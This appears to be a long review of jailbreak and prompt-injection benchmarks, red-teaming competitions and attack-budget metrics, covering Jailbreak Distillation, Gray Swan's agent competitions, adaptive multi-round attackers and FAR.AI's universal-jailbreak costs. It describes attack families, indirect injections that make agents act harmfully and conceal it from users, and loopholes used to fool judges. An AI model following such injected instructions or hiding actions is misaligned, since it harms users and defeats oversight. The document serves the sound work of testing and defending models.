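Chao and colleagues hope developers will train on the archived prompts to make models safer. Once developers do, those prompts are contaminated, and the leaderboard depends on a steady supply of new attacks.

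### Two years later

Both designs make renewal possible, but people still have to do it, and neither benchmark seems to have had a second edition. HarmBench's official results cover models from early 2024 and before. Chao and colleagues planned to update JailbreakBench periodically, including with new tests of closed models, but its website still listed it as "v0" in January 2026.

Results for recent models therefore come mostly from other researchers who reuse the goals or the attack programs with their own judges and settings. The HELM Safety leaderboard is one example. These results can't be compared directly with the 2024 scores, but together they give a fair idea of how well the attacks still work on newer models.

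*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reran 11 published attacks on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that the attacks worked less often on the newer models. Its judge removes material that the attack has added to the response, such as a fictional frame, and counts a success only if what remains is a complete answer to the harmful question. Newer models are usually better at giving complete answers, which should raise their attack success rates under this rule, so the fall is probably due to better safeguards.

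Some attacks have aged much faster than others. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested three recent Claude models on 7,826 harmful goals and counted a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Attacks based on fixed templates, such as ciphers and role-play, succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in roughly 50,000 attempts on each model. Every model still had a double-digit success rate in at least one test. Most of the remaining successes came from adaptive attacks, which revise their prompts in response to the target's behavior. This probably explains why they still work more often.

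But they did little to separate the three models, which differed mainly on attacks that use persuasion. So an adaptive attack can still find failures even when it doesn't help much to rank the best models.

The gaps are wider across developers. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), the Claude models had violation rates near zero with or without jailbreak attacks. The violation rate of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max rose from 0.33% on plain requests to 11.07% under attack, and that of DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale reached 45.33%. Attacks still separated these models when plain requests barely did, but the test was close to saturation for the Claude models.

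These studies can't show why the older attacks are failing. Developers may have trained their models on the output of these particular programs, or the models may have become better at recognising harmful requests in any form.

### Adding new attacks to the collection

One way to renew a benchmark is to keep adding attacks, but programmers have to read each new paper, rewrite the method for the benchmark's software and check that it works. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to do this work. One agent turns the paper into a detailed specification. A second writes the program, and a third compares it with the specification line by line and sends it back if anything is missing. The researchers then run the finished program under the original paper's conditions and compare its success rate with the paper's.

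They reproduced 30 attacks this way, eight of them from the paper's text alone. Each took 28.2 minutes on average, so a benchmark could in principle include a new attack on the day its paper appears.

On average, the reproduced success rates were only 0.26 percentage points above the published ones, but this makes the copies look more accurate than they are because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Individual results ranged from 16 points too low to 20 points too high, with a typical error of 5.7 points. The procedure was also biased, since a program got an extra round of repairs if its success rate was more than 10 points too low but not if it was too high.

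An accurate copy of an attack can still be out of date. Fang and colleagues checked each program against the newest GPT model in the original paper's main results, which may be several generations old. They then ran all 30 attacks on ten models, with GPT-5.1 among the newest, using one fixed judge. However, the harmful goals in that test came from AdvBench, which has been public since 2023. The system can renew the attacks quickly, but a model that has learned to refuse AdvBench's requests would still have an advantage.

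### Jailbreak Distillation: a new prompt set for everyone

Rerunning attacks on every model takes a lot of computing. It also makes comparison harder, because each model faces different prompts and the attacker may not have made the same effort on each. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, try to avoid both problems by running the attacks only when they build the benchmark. The procedure has five steps:

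1. Start with seed goals. The researchers used HarmBench's 200 self-contained requests.
2. Run published attack programs on a few small "development models". They used four downloadable models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: two versions of Llama, one of Google's Gemma and one of OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI.
3. Collect all the resulting prompts in a candidate pool.
4. Try the prompts on all the development models and select those that work best. The standard set has 500.
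5. Give this set to the models under test, none of which had any part in building it.

Zhang and colleagues built one benchmark from four attacks that use a single message and another from four that use a whole conversation. To renew either, they can add an attack or a development model, or rerun the procedure with different random choices.

The main experiment tested ten other models, including larger and newer relatives of the development models, as well as GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1. The prompts were made for small models, so they are transfer attacks on all ten. A low score therefore shows only that these prompts didn't work, and an attacker who adapted them to the target might do better.

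### How to score a benchmark

Zhang and colleagues use effectiveness and separability as two of their main measures of a benchmark's quality. Suppose the benchmark $B$ consists of pairs of a goal $g$ and an attack prompt $p$. The model $M$ gives the response $M(p)$, and the judge $J$ returns 1 if that response is a successful jailbreak and 0 if not. The model's attack success rate is the average verdict:

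$$\text{ASR}(M;B) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(g,p)\in B} J(g, M(p))$$

Effectiveness is the average of these rates over all the tested models $\mathcal{M}$:

$$\text{Eff}(B;\mathcal{M}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{M\in\mathcal{M}} \text{ASR}(M;B)$$

For separability, the researchers compute a 95% confidence interval $C_i$ for each model's ASR by drawing many random resamples of the results. They then count the pairs of models whose intervals don't overlap:

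$$\text{Sep}(B;\mathcal{M}) = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } C_i \cap C_j = \emptyset}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

With 500 prompts and an ASR of 80%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 76.5% to 83.5%. A second model tested on as many prompts would need an ASR of about 87% for its interval to lie entirely above the first.

Effectiveness and separability can conflict. A benchmark with 100% effectiveness would jailbreak every model on every prompt, so its separability would be zero. High effectiveness helps find weaknesses, but it doesn't show that a benchmark has avoided saturation.

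### Choosing the prompts

Selection can favour one measure over the other. Suppose, for example, that there are three development models, A, B and C, and a pool of six prompts for three goals, and that the benchmark has room for three prompts.

| Prompt | Goal | Breaks A | Breaks B | Breaks C | Models broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| 2 | X | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
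| 3 | X | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| 4 | Y | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| 5 | Y | yes | no | no | 1 |
| 6 | Z | yes | no | no | 1 |

The simplest method, RankBySuccess, selects the prompts that break the most models, in this case prompts 1, 2 and 3. Their effectiveness on the development models is 100%, but the resulting benchmark covers only goal X, and all three models get the same score.

BestPerGoal goes through the goals in turn and takes the best remaining prompt for each. It picks one of the first three prompts for X, then prompt 4 for Y and prompt 6 for Z. Model A now fails on all three prompts, B on two and C on one. Effectiveness drops to 67% (six successes in nine attempts), but the benchmark covers every goal and the models have different scores. Three prompts would be too few to establish those differences statistically, though 500 with the same failure rates would be plenty. In a larger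 benchmark, BestPerGoal goes through the goals again, favouring prompts that break models the earlier prompts for that goal didn't break.

A third method, CombinedSelection, takes the best prompt for each goal and then fills the remaining places with whatever breaks the most models.

### Results on ten held-out models

The table gives the main results for single-message prompts. Coverage is the share of seed goals that appear in the benchmark.

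| Prompt set | Effectiveness | Separability | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench prompts | 18.4% | 75.6% | 100% |
| WildJailbreaks, a static set of jailbreaks | 63.2% | 86.7% | 100% |
| Best single attack program | 69.9% | 77.8% | 98.5% |
| Pool, random selection | 53.1% | 86.7% | 95% |
| Pool, RankBySuccess | 81.8% | 71.1% | 77.5% |
| Pool, BestPerGoal | 73.3% | 84.4% | 100% |
| Pool, CombinedSelection | 80.3% | 75.6% | 100% |

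RankBySuccess was far more effective than the HarmBench prompts (81.8% against 18.4%), but most of this gap is probably because the HarmBench prompts were plain requests rather than attacks. The HarmBench set appears to contain one such request per goal, since its ASR equals the share of goals on which it succeeded at least once. HarmBench's own procedure would have run attack programs on those requests.

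Random selection from the same pool is a better comparison. It reached 53.1%, so choosing prompts by their success on the development models added almost 29 points. This gain is good evidence for Zhang and colleagues' assumption that a prompt which breaks several small models will also break others. In a wider test on 13 models, including specialised medical and coding models, the RankBySuccess set had an ASR above 60% on every one.

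The results for separability are less favourable. RankBySuccess distinguished 32 of the 45 pairs of models, two fewer than the HarmBench prompts. BestPerGoal distinguished 38. Random selection and the older WildJailbreaks set each distinguished 39, more than any of the three selection methods. At the time of these tests, a good static set separated models at least as well as a freshly generated one.

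The most effective set was already close to the top of the scale. Six of the ten models had an ASR of 90.2% or higher, and the average was pulled down by one specially defended version of Llama 3 8B, which scored 7.0%. A developer comparing models in 2025 would have been better off with BestPerGoal, or even a random selection, although scores this high leave room for later models to improve.

Effectiveness and separability also don't always trade off against each other. For whole conversations, CombinedSelection had the highest effectiveness (78.1%) and separability (80.0%) of the four selection methods, while BestPerGoal had the lowest separability (62.2%). Benchmark makers would have to measure both each time they build a new set.

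Selection may also favour prompts that the judge scores wrongly. If a prompt leads models to write something harmless but alarming, the judge may mark the responses as harmful for every development model, which would rank the prompt near the top. For conversations, Zhang and colleagues checked their judge against three human experts on 100 examples, and it agreed with the majority on 98. But errors may be more common among the chosen prompts than in an ordinary sample, because selection picks out extreme cases.

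### Does a rebuilt set give the same ranking?

If a published set leaks into training data, its makers need a replacement that ranks models in the same way. Zhang and colleagues tested this by removing all the prompts in their RankBySuccess benchmark from the pool and building a second set from what remained. They then compared the two rankings of the ten models using Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement that is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones:

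$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}} = \frac{41 - 4}{45} \approx 0.822$$

The new set reversed the order of four of the 45 pairs of models. This is good agreement, especially as 13 of the pairs couldn't be confidently separated using the first set, so most or all of the reversals may be between models that were practically tied. Smaller changes to the procedure altered the ranking less. Doubling the number of prompts to 1,000 gave a tau of 0.956, and leaving out one family of development models gave values between 0.867 and 0.911.

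Leaving out a model family also tests whether the benchmark is biased against the models used to develop it, a concern that critics raised about Adversarial NLI. When Zhang and colleagues dropped Gemma from the development models, the ASR of Gemma 2 27B fell from 90.2% to 88.6%, and that of Gemma 3 12B from 97.4% to 96.8%. Dropping the Llama models lowered the ASR of Llama 3.1 70B by 0.2 points. The researchers found no evidence of significant bias. A slight bias would produce small drops like these, but using fewer development models also makes the prompts less effective in general. A bias would also be hard to see in models that already fail on more than 90% of prompts.

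The rebuilding experiment took place at a single point in time. Both sets came from the same goals, attacks and development models, and were tested on the same ten models, none of which could have trained on the first set. The result shows that the makers can replace leaked prompts without changing the ranking much, but not what would happen after developers had spent two years training on published sets and on the output of the same attack programs. The seed goals would also be two years older, because rebuilding replaces only the prompts.

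Testing this would require repeating the whole procedure with later models, and no such rerun seems to have appeared since the paper was published in November 2025. Zhang and colleagues found that adding more attacks and development models made the benchmark more effective, which gives some reason to expect updates to help, but all of those models and attacks were available at the time. Small downloadable models may also become a worse guide to the leading ones if the leading companies' safeguards improve faster.

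A rebuild is also not entirely automatic. Zhang and colleagues say it needs "minimal human effort", but someone has to get each new attack program running, and some of the programs are slow. One has to discover strategies before it attacks anything. Even half of its original schedule would have taken more than seven days on a high-end graphics processor, so they shortened it further. Once the set exists, testing another model takes only 500 queries.

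### Adapting the prompts during the test

*GuardVal* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) instead gives up the shared prompts. An attacking language model writes a scenario for the target, assesses the response and revises the scenario until the attack succeeds. PAIR already works roughly like this, but GuardVal also measures how much each new attempt differs from the last. If the attempts become repetitive, it pushes the attacker to try something else. The researchers applied it to eight models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-4, in ten areas such as crime, misinformation and hate speech.

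The benchmark stores no prompts that a developer could train on, and it gets harder as the target model resists. But if one model resists for longer than another, it may be more robust, or the attacker may have happened to write weaker scenarios for it. The paper acknowledges that results from different adaptive test sets can't show which of two models is more robust. It proposes to correct for this by also scoring each model as an attacker, which makes a model's safety score depend partly on how good it is at jailbreaking others.

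## What do open attack competitions add?

Automatic renewal depends on attacks that somebody has already programmed. Open competitions pay members of the public to look for new ones by attacking live models. As in Dynabench, participants see the model's response immediately and can try again if they fail. The organisers keep the attacks that worked and use them to test later models.

The largest competitions target agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email or a database. In a direct attack, the user gets the agent to break its rules, much as in a jailbreak. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, and the user is the victim. Results for indirect attacks are therefore weak evidence about jailbreaks, but refreshing a test of indirect attacks raises the same difficulties as refreshing a jailbreak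 test.

### A month of attacks on 22 models

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK government's AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 invented scenarios. In one, the agent acted as a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and the participant had to obtain another patient's data. The organisers hid the models' names and released the scenarios in four weekly waves.

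A program, a panel of three language models, or both judged each submission. Participants could appeal to a stronger model and then to staff at the institute.

Participants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Gray Swan (2025) reported success rates per attempt ranging from 1.47% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 6.49% for Llama 3.3 70B, or about one success in 68 attempts and one in 15. But participants broke every model in every scenario at least once, so the attack success rate (ASR) by scenario was 100% for all 22 models and did not separate them. The rates per attempt did, because they reflected how much work it took to break each model.

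### Turning the attacks into a benchmark

Zou and colleagues used the submissions to build the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark. They filtered the successful attacks with a stricter judge, then sampled up to five for each combination of model and scenario. This gave 4,700 of a possible 4,840 attacks, so robust and weak models contributed almost equally.

Zou and colleagues ran ART on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. With one attack per scenario, models failed in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten attacks per scenario, most models failed in nearly all scenarios. Zou and colleagues present this as a sign that the benchmark is rigorous, but it also means ART was nearly saturated from the start unless the attacker had very few tries.

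The stricter judge was needed because some participants had passed the automatic judges without achieving the goal. One scenario required the agent to break a rule against writing in French, and a participant got it to repeat a single French word that resembles an English one. Another required the agent to knowingly overcharge for insulin, and a participant convinced it that the product was ten times as concentrated, which made the price seem fair. Prize money gives people a reason to look for such loopholes, so judge errors may be more common in a competition than in an ordinary test.

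Attacks that succeeded against robust models usually transferred well to weaker ones, and related models tended to share weaknesses. Some attacks worked in many scenarios with only minor changes; one template broke Gemini 1.5 Flash in 58% of scenarios and Llama 3.3 70B in 33%. A set of 4,700 attacks may therefore contain far fewer distinct ideas.

Zou and colleagues planned to keep ART private and update it through future competitions. Keeping it private protects it from web crawls but not necessarily from developers, because Gray Swan gave the full attack dataset to the companies that co-sponsored the competition. Those companies could use it to measure their next models, but training on it would contaminate the benchmark. By contrast, *LLMail-Inject* (2025) is an open dataset of attacks from a Microsoft competition.

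### What the prizes reward

The rules of Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* allotted half of the $171,800 in prizes to the participants with the highest number of successful attacks, or "breaks". Another $45,000 paid for individual breaks, at the same rate for every model. Smaller prizes went to newcomers, people who found harmless requests that agents refused, and the first person to break a model in all of a wave's scenarios.

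Paying the same for every break should encourage people to attack easy models. Gray Swan gave $5 as an example of what someone might earn for a break. At that rate, attackers would have earned an average of about 32 cents per attempt on Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 7 cents on the reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Participants made more attempts on the robust models. The standard version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet received the most, at 118,905, while Llama 3.3 70B received 76,228. This is probably because each participant could score only once per model and scenario, so anyone who had broken an easy model had to move on to a harder one to score again in that scenario. The weak models still had more successful attempts, with 4,951 on Llama 3.3 70B compared with 1,918 on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

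The participants' leaderboard saturated too. The top five all finished with 924 breaks, which equals 44 scenarios multiplied by 21 models, so they had probably broken everything that counted. Gray Swan had to rank them by speed. The ten leading participants won about 31% of the prize money and made at least 14% of the successful attacks.

Some competitions reward things other than quantity. In *Announcing the Winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025), Microsoft describes a $10,000 competition with bonus points for levels few teams solved. Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33* challenge offered four $250 prizes for the most interesting attacks. A benchmark built from either would probably contain more unusual attacks than one built from a competition that rewards quantity, but perhaps too few to compare many models.

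### A second competition, with different attackers

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a follow-up that used only indirect attacks. Participants had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, keep it from revealing this in its final message to the user. The success rates in the table are per attempt.

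| | 2025 competition | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Length | One month | Three weeks |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Lowest success rate | 1.47% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning) | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Highest success rate | 6.49% (Llama 3.3 70B) | 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

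Participants broke Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, whereas the earlier competition had found a break for every model in every scenario. Opus 4.5 may well be more robust than the 2025 models. But it faced only about 12,000 attempts, roughly a tenth as many as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, and attackers had to meet the extra condition of concealment. Their task was easier in another way, because they could see the whole conversation before writing their attack. The effects of these differences can't be separated using the published scores.

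The participants also change from one competition to the next. Prize money, which affects who takes part, varies widely. Gray Swan offered $1,000 in total at DEF CON 33, $20,000 for its *Dangerous Reasoning Challenge* in May 2025 and $300,000 for the October 2026 relaunch, as Kahn reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026). The company once listed about 6,600 community members, and Gray Swan (2026) counted more than 23,000 by December 2026. Returning participants bring techniques that worked before, while newcomers may lower the average skill. The top ten in the 2025 competition won fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the UK institute, which could take some of the best attackers out of later rounds.

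A few participants can make a large difference to the results. In the follow-up, the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. One person's template worked, with minor changes, in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Without that person, several models might have looked more robust.

Comparisons within one competition are more reliable. Most models in the follow-up faced between 130 and 160 different attackers, and the ranking stayed largely stable as attempts accumulated. Dziemian and colleagues also found no clear link between how many people attacked a model and how often they succeeded.

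Even so, the success rates are less certain than the number of attempts suggests. The researchers report a rate of 4.82% for agents that use text-based tools, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. The interval is so narrow that they appear to have treated every attempt as independent, although many came from the same people reusing the same ideas.

Models that join late face a further disadvantage. OpenAI's o3 entered near the end of the 2025 competition, when participants had weeks of experience and could start with attacks that had worked on other models. Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks against o3.

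### Do stored attacks go stale?

To test directly whether stored attacks become outdated, researchers could run the previous round's attacks on a new model and have people attack that model live in the same scenarios. If the old attacks failed while the live ones worked, the stored set would be outdated. Neither paper reports this comparison for a later generation of models.

The closest evidence comes from Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the follow-up competition. Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 previously successful attacks on 15 models. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison puts Gemini 2.5 Pro at a disadvantage because 344 of the attacks had come from people targeting it. But even if all 344 worked again, the remaining attacks still worked about 37% of the time, so most of the gap must have another cause. Live attacks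 would be needed to tell whether Gemini 3 Pro is more robust in general or resists these attacks but is still vulnerable to new ones.

A stored set of attacks can underestimate what attackers can do to a strong model, as the results for Claude Opus 4.5 show. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus. The 44 attacks collected from Opus worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, but they make up less than 2% of the set because Opus was so hard to break.

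Opus failed on 2.5% of the whole set, or about 67 attacks. At least half of the 44 attacks designed for Opus worked again when the researchers reran them, so they account for roughly a third or more of those failures. The set would have no attacks designed for a future model, so one as robust as Opus could have a very low failure rate without being hard for people to break.

Some attack families last longer than individual prompts. Zou and colleagues listed text that imitates the model's own reasoning among the common techniques of early 2025, and it had the highest success rate of any technique in the follow-up, at 4.3%. But developers can train against a family once they know about it. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes a version of this attack that fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time and the later GPT-5.6 Sol less than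 10% of the time. By then, OpenAI had trained its models on attacks from GPT-Red, the automated attacker that found this version.

Dziemian and colleagues list ART as a benchmark that is not updated, although the original plan was to update it. They intend to hold new competitions with new scenarios and current models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists competition rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. If Gray Swan ran its older attacks on the models in these rounds, it could directly measure how the attacks age, but it doesn't appear to have published such a comparison.

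### People against programs

OpenAI recreated the scenarios from the follow-up competition and had GPT-Red, an automated attacker, attack GPT-5.1 in those GPT-Red had not trained on. Help Net Security reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them, while people had succeeded in only "a small share".

This probably shows that a specially trained attacker can find many weaknesses that a short competition misses, but it doesn't show how much better GPT-Red is than people for the same effort. The human participants divided their time among 13 models, and GPT-5.1 was available only in the second of the two main waves. OpenAI used as much computing power to train GPT-Red as it used for some of its largest post-training runs. The figures are also the company's own, and the report gives no exact success rate for people. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) also tested human and automated attacks against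 the same defences, but applied a stricter standard of success to the human attacks.

Like GCG, GPT-Red has become less useful for testing models trained against it. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, according to OpenAI, but people using other methods may still succeed. Competitions also help build automated attackers. Gray Swan trains its attacker, Shade, on data from its competitions, according to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*.

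### What a competition costs

The 2025 competition paid about $2.80 in prizes per successful attack, and the follow-up paid about $4.60. Each benchmark item costs more because organisers discard most successful attacks. Prizes came to about $37 for each of the 4,700 attacks kept in ART and $15 for each of the 2,679 in the later set. By comparison, an Adversarial NLI example cost about $1.00 to write and check.

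These figures exclude the cost of running the models, building the scenarios and judging appeals. They also exclude much unpaid work, since only 161 participants won money in the 2025 competition. Forbes describes a security engineer who earned $10,000 from more than 1,000 challenges over nearly a year, or less than $10 per challenge.

Once the attacks exist, they are cheap to reuse. Zou and colleagues put the computing cost of their transfer experiments at around $1,000, less than 1% of the competition's prize money.

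## How are the attacker's strength and cost held fixed?

In Gray Swan's 2025 competition, only 1.47% of attempts on the reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded. But participants broke the model in every scenario, making an average of about 1,900 attempts per model and scenario. An attack success rate (ASR) therefore means little without an attack budget, which is the number of queries or the amount of computing, money or expert time that the attacker may use.

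Refreshed benchmarks need to control the attacker's budget more carefully than static ones. If attacks get stronger or cheaper between two releases, a model can score worse on the second without having changed.

### What repeated attempts do to a success rate

Suppose each attempt on a harmful goal has the same chance $p$ of success, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

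$$P = 1-(1-p)^k$$

because all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. With a 1% chance per try, the attacker succeeds on about 10% of goals within ten tries and 63% within 100.

The formula applies to one goal at a time, so using the average success rate across goals can be misleading. Suppose the attacker has a 2% chance per try on half the goals and no chance on the other half. The average is 1%, but after 100 tries the attacker has succeeded on 87% of the first half and none of the second, or 43% overall. After 1,000 tries the overall figure is about 50%, the maximum. Two models with the same average one-try ASR can therefore differ a lot after many tries, and testers need the success rate for each goal to predict the difference.

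Real attempts are rarely independent. Resending one prompt to a model that always picks the most probable next token produces the same response. An attacker that learns from its failures can do better than the formula predicts.

### Fifteen rounds with an attacker that learns

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, ICML 2026) measured how much extra rounds help the attacker. Its benchmark has 21 scenarios in which a language model does an office task and the attacker controls part of the text it reads. In one, the model decides whether to accept a scientific paper with low review scores, and the attacker writes the authors' reply to the reviewers. Most scenarios involve prompt injection or leaked secrets, so the exact success rates don't carry over to jailbreaks.

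The attacker is also a language model. It has up to 15 rounds and sees how the defender responded to each earlier attempt, while the defender starts every round with no memory of earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked all three models, including itself, in 945 contests total. The table shows the share of contests that the attackers had won by each round.

| Rounds allowed | Against Opus 4.6 | Against GPT-5.4 | Against Gemini 2.5 Pro | All |
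|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

If the researchers had scored only the first round, the benchmark would have looked saturated, with every model at 0% or 1%. The attackers were still winning new contests when the researchers stopped them at round 15, a limit set to save computing. The ranking also changed with the number of rounds. GPT-5.4 was slightly ahead of Opus after ten rounds and slightly behind after 15, although both gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

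If the attackers had kept winning at their first-round rate of 0.3% per round, they would have won only about 4.7% of contests by round 15. That rate comes from three wins, so the comparison is weak evidence that they were learning. A separate experiment on three scenarios gives stronger evidence. With 15 attempts per contest, an attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the responses won 13 of 36 contests, but it won none of 36 without that history.

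The defender's memory also affects how often attackers win. In another experiment, the attackers won 31 of 54 contests against defenders that started fresh each round, but 17 of 54 when the defenders could see the earlier rounds. Specifying a budget of 15 queries is therefore not enough without also specifying what each side remembers and whether the attacker may start a new conversation.

These rates also depend on the scoring rules. The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gave 8.3% to 19.0% after 15 rounds, compared with 7.9% to 16.8% in the fuller paper. When the researchers counted protected text anywhere in the response, including in refusals, the number of wins rose from 108 to 152 without any new attacks. Under that rule, Opus had a higher attack success rate than GPT-5.4.

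### Four ways to measure a budget

Testers can limit an attacker in four units. Each leaves something free to change between one release and the next.

| Unit | What it holds fixed | What can drift |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | The number of chances to get a harmful response | The quality of each attempt, and any preparation before the test |
| Computing | The amount of calculation | How good an attack the same calculation produces |
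| Money | The attacker's spending | Prices, including the price of the model under attack |
| Expert hours | Skilled working time | The expert's skill and tools, and which attacks are already public |

Queries are the easiest part of an attacker's effort to count, and JailbreakBench requires submitters to report them. But 15 queries from one attacker can be more effective than 15 from another. In the 945 contests, Opus won 16.8% of the time as the attacker and GPT-5.4 won 5.4%, against the same three defenders. A benchmark that changed its attack model between releases could shift its scores by a similar amount. Query counts also leave out preparation, such as the computing power OpenAI used to train GPT-Red.

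*Compute-Aware Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Language Models* similarly objects that success after a given number of queries shows how often an attack works but "not at what cost". A computing budget can include the computing used to prepare an attack, and it allows a fairer comparison between a program that takes thousands of small steps and a large model that writes a few prompts. However, the same budget produces a better attacker each year as models become more efficient. Outsiders also have to guess how much computing a closed model uses, because companies rarely publish its size.

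Measuring the attacker's budget in money combines queries and computing in a single figure that non-specialists can understand, but prices change. If the price per query halves, a budget that paid for 100 tries pays for 200. At a 1% chance per try, that raises the chance of success from 63% to 87%, although neither the attacker nor the model has changed. A company could also make its model look up to twice as expensive to jailbreak by doubling its prices, without improving any safeguard.

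Expert hours include human skill, which the other three units leave out. They are also the hardest to repeat, because next year's expert will have better tools and more published attacks to start from.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, launched its AI Security Leaderboard in July 2026. The leaderboard estimates how much money an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak, a reusable template that works on most harmful requests in a domain. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests behind it.

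The attacks combine 67 techniques, of which 23 carry the harmful request and 44 add context, change the format or follow up on the model's response. Most of the techniques come from public sources, but the researchers rewrote them because companies tend to patch the exact prompts that circulate. The researchers drew 1,000 of the more than 100 million possible combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them) put together another 500.

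Every model faces the same 1,500 candidates, so the attacker's effort is the same for each. None of the candidates adapts to the target. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because a separate search against every model would have cost too much, but they acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models.

The 360 harmful goals cover five domains, with 72 in each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical requests that outside experts reviewed, and half are requests whose harmful purpose is obvious. Running every candidate on every goal for four models would take more than two million tests. The researchers therefore search in three stages, separately for each model and domain:

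1. They try each candidate on 8 goals and keep it if it works on at least 4.
2. They try the survivors on 24 new goals and keep those that work on at least 12.
3. They run the remaining candidates on all 72 goals. A candidate that works on at least 54, or 75%, counts as a universal jailbreak.

The first stage saves a lot of money and rejects few effective candidates. A candidate that works on 75% of goals has about a 97% chance of passing, assuming its successes are independent, while one that works on 10% has about a 0.5% chance.

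| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert candidates | Average cost by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

About 77% of the red-teamer's candidates were universal jailbreaks for Grok, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. For Gemini the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The prices in the table cover only random search, not the red-teamer's time or the cost of building the toolkit. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch statement, cautions that the dollar figures indicate how difficult the search is and are not market prices for a jailbreak.

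Errors by the automated judges probably make the models look somewhat safer than they are. The judges agreed with people on 89% of 600 responses, and they rarely mistook a safe response for a harmful one. But they missed 23.6% of the responses that people labelled as successful jailbreaks. If those misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that scored 75% would have worked on about 98% of goals.

In biology the judges missed a third of the successes, so even a jailbreak that always worked would score about 67% on average. This may be one reason the random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. There must be other reasons too, because the expert candidates produced ten for the older Grok 4.3. Filters also blocked more than 80% of plain biology requests to Grok 4.5 and nearly all of those to Gemini before the model could respond.

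### From jailbreaks found to dollars

The $58 for Grok is what FAR.AI spent on the random search divided by the 63 jailbreaks it found, which implies total spending of about $3,650. Most attackers need only one jailbreak. Timm and colleagues therefore also model an attacker who tests candidates one at a time and stops at the first that works. This attacker tries each candidate on 8 goals and runs the survivors on enough others to make 103 tests in all, which is enough to be reasonably confident that a jailbreak clears the 75% bar. The expected cost is roughly

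$$\text{cost} = c \times \left[\,8 + s\,(103-8)\,\right] \times \frac{1}{w} \times r$$

Here $c$ is the price of one test, $s$ is the share of candidates that pass the first check, and $w$ is the share that pass both checks. The correction $r$ is 1 when the successful candidates are all different and rises when many are close copies of each other.

Suppose a test costs $0.10, 5% of candidates pass the first check, 2% pass both, and none are copies. The attacker goes through 50 candidates and runs an average of 12.75 tests on each, which costs about $64. Running all 103 tests on every candidate would cost about $515.

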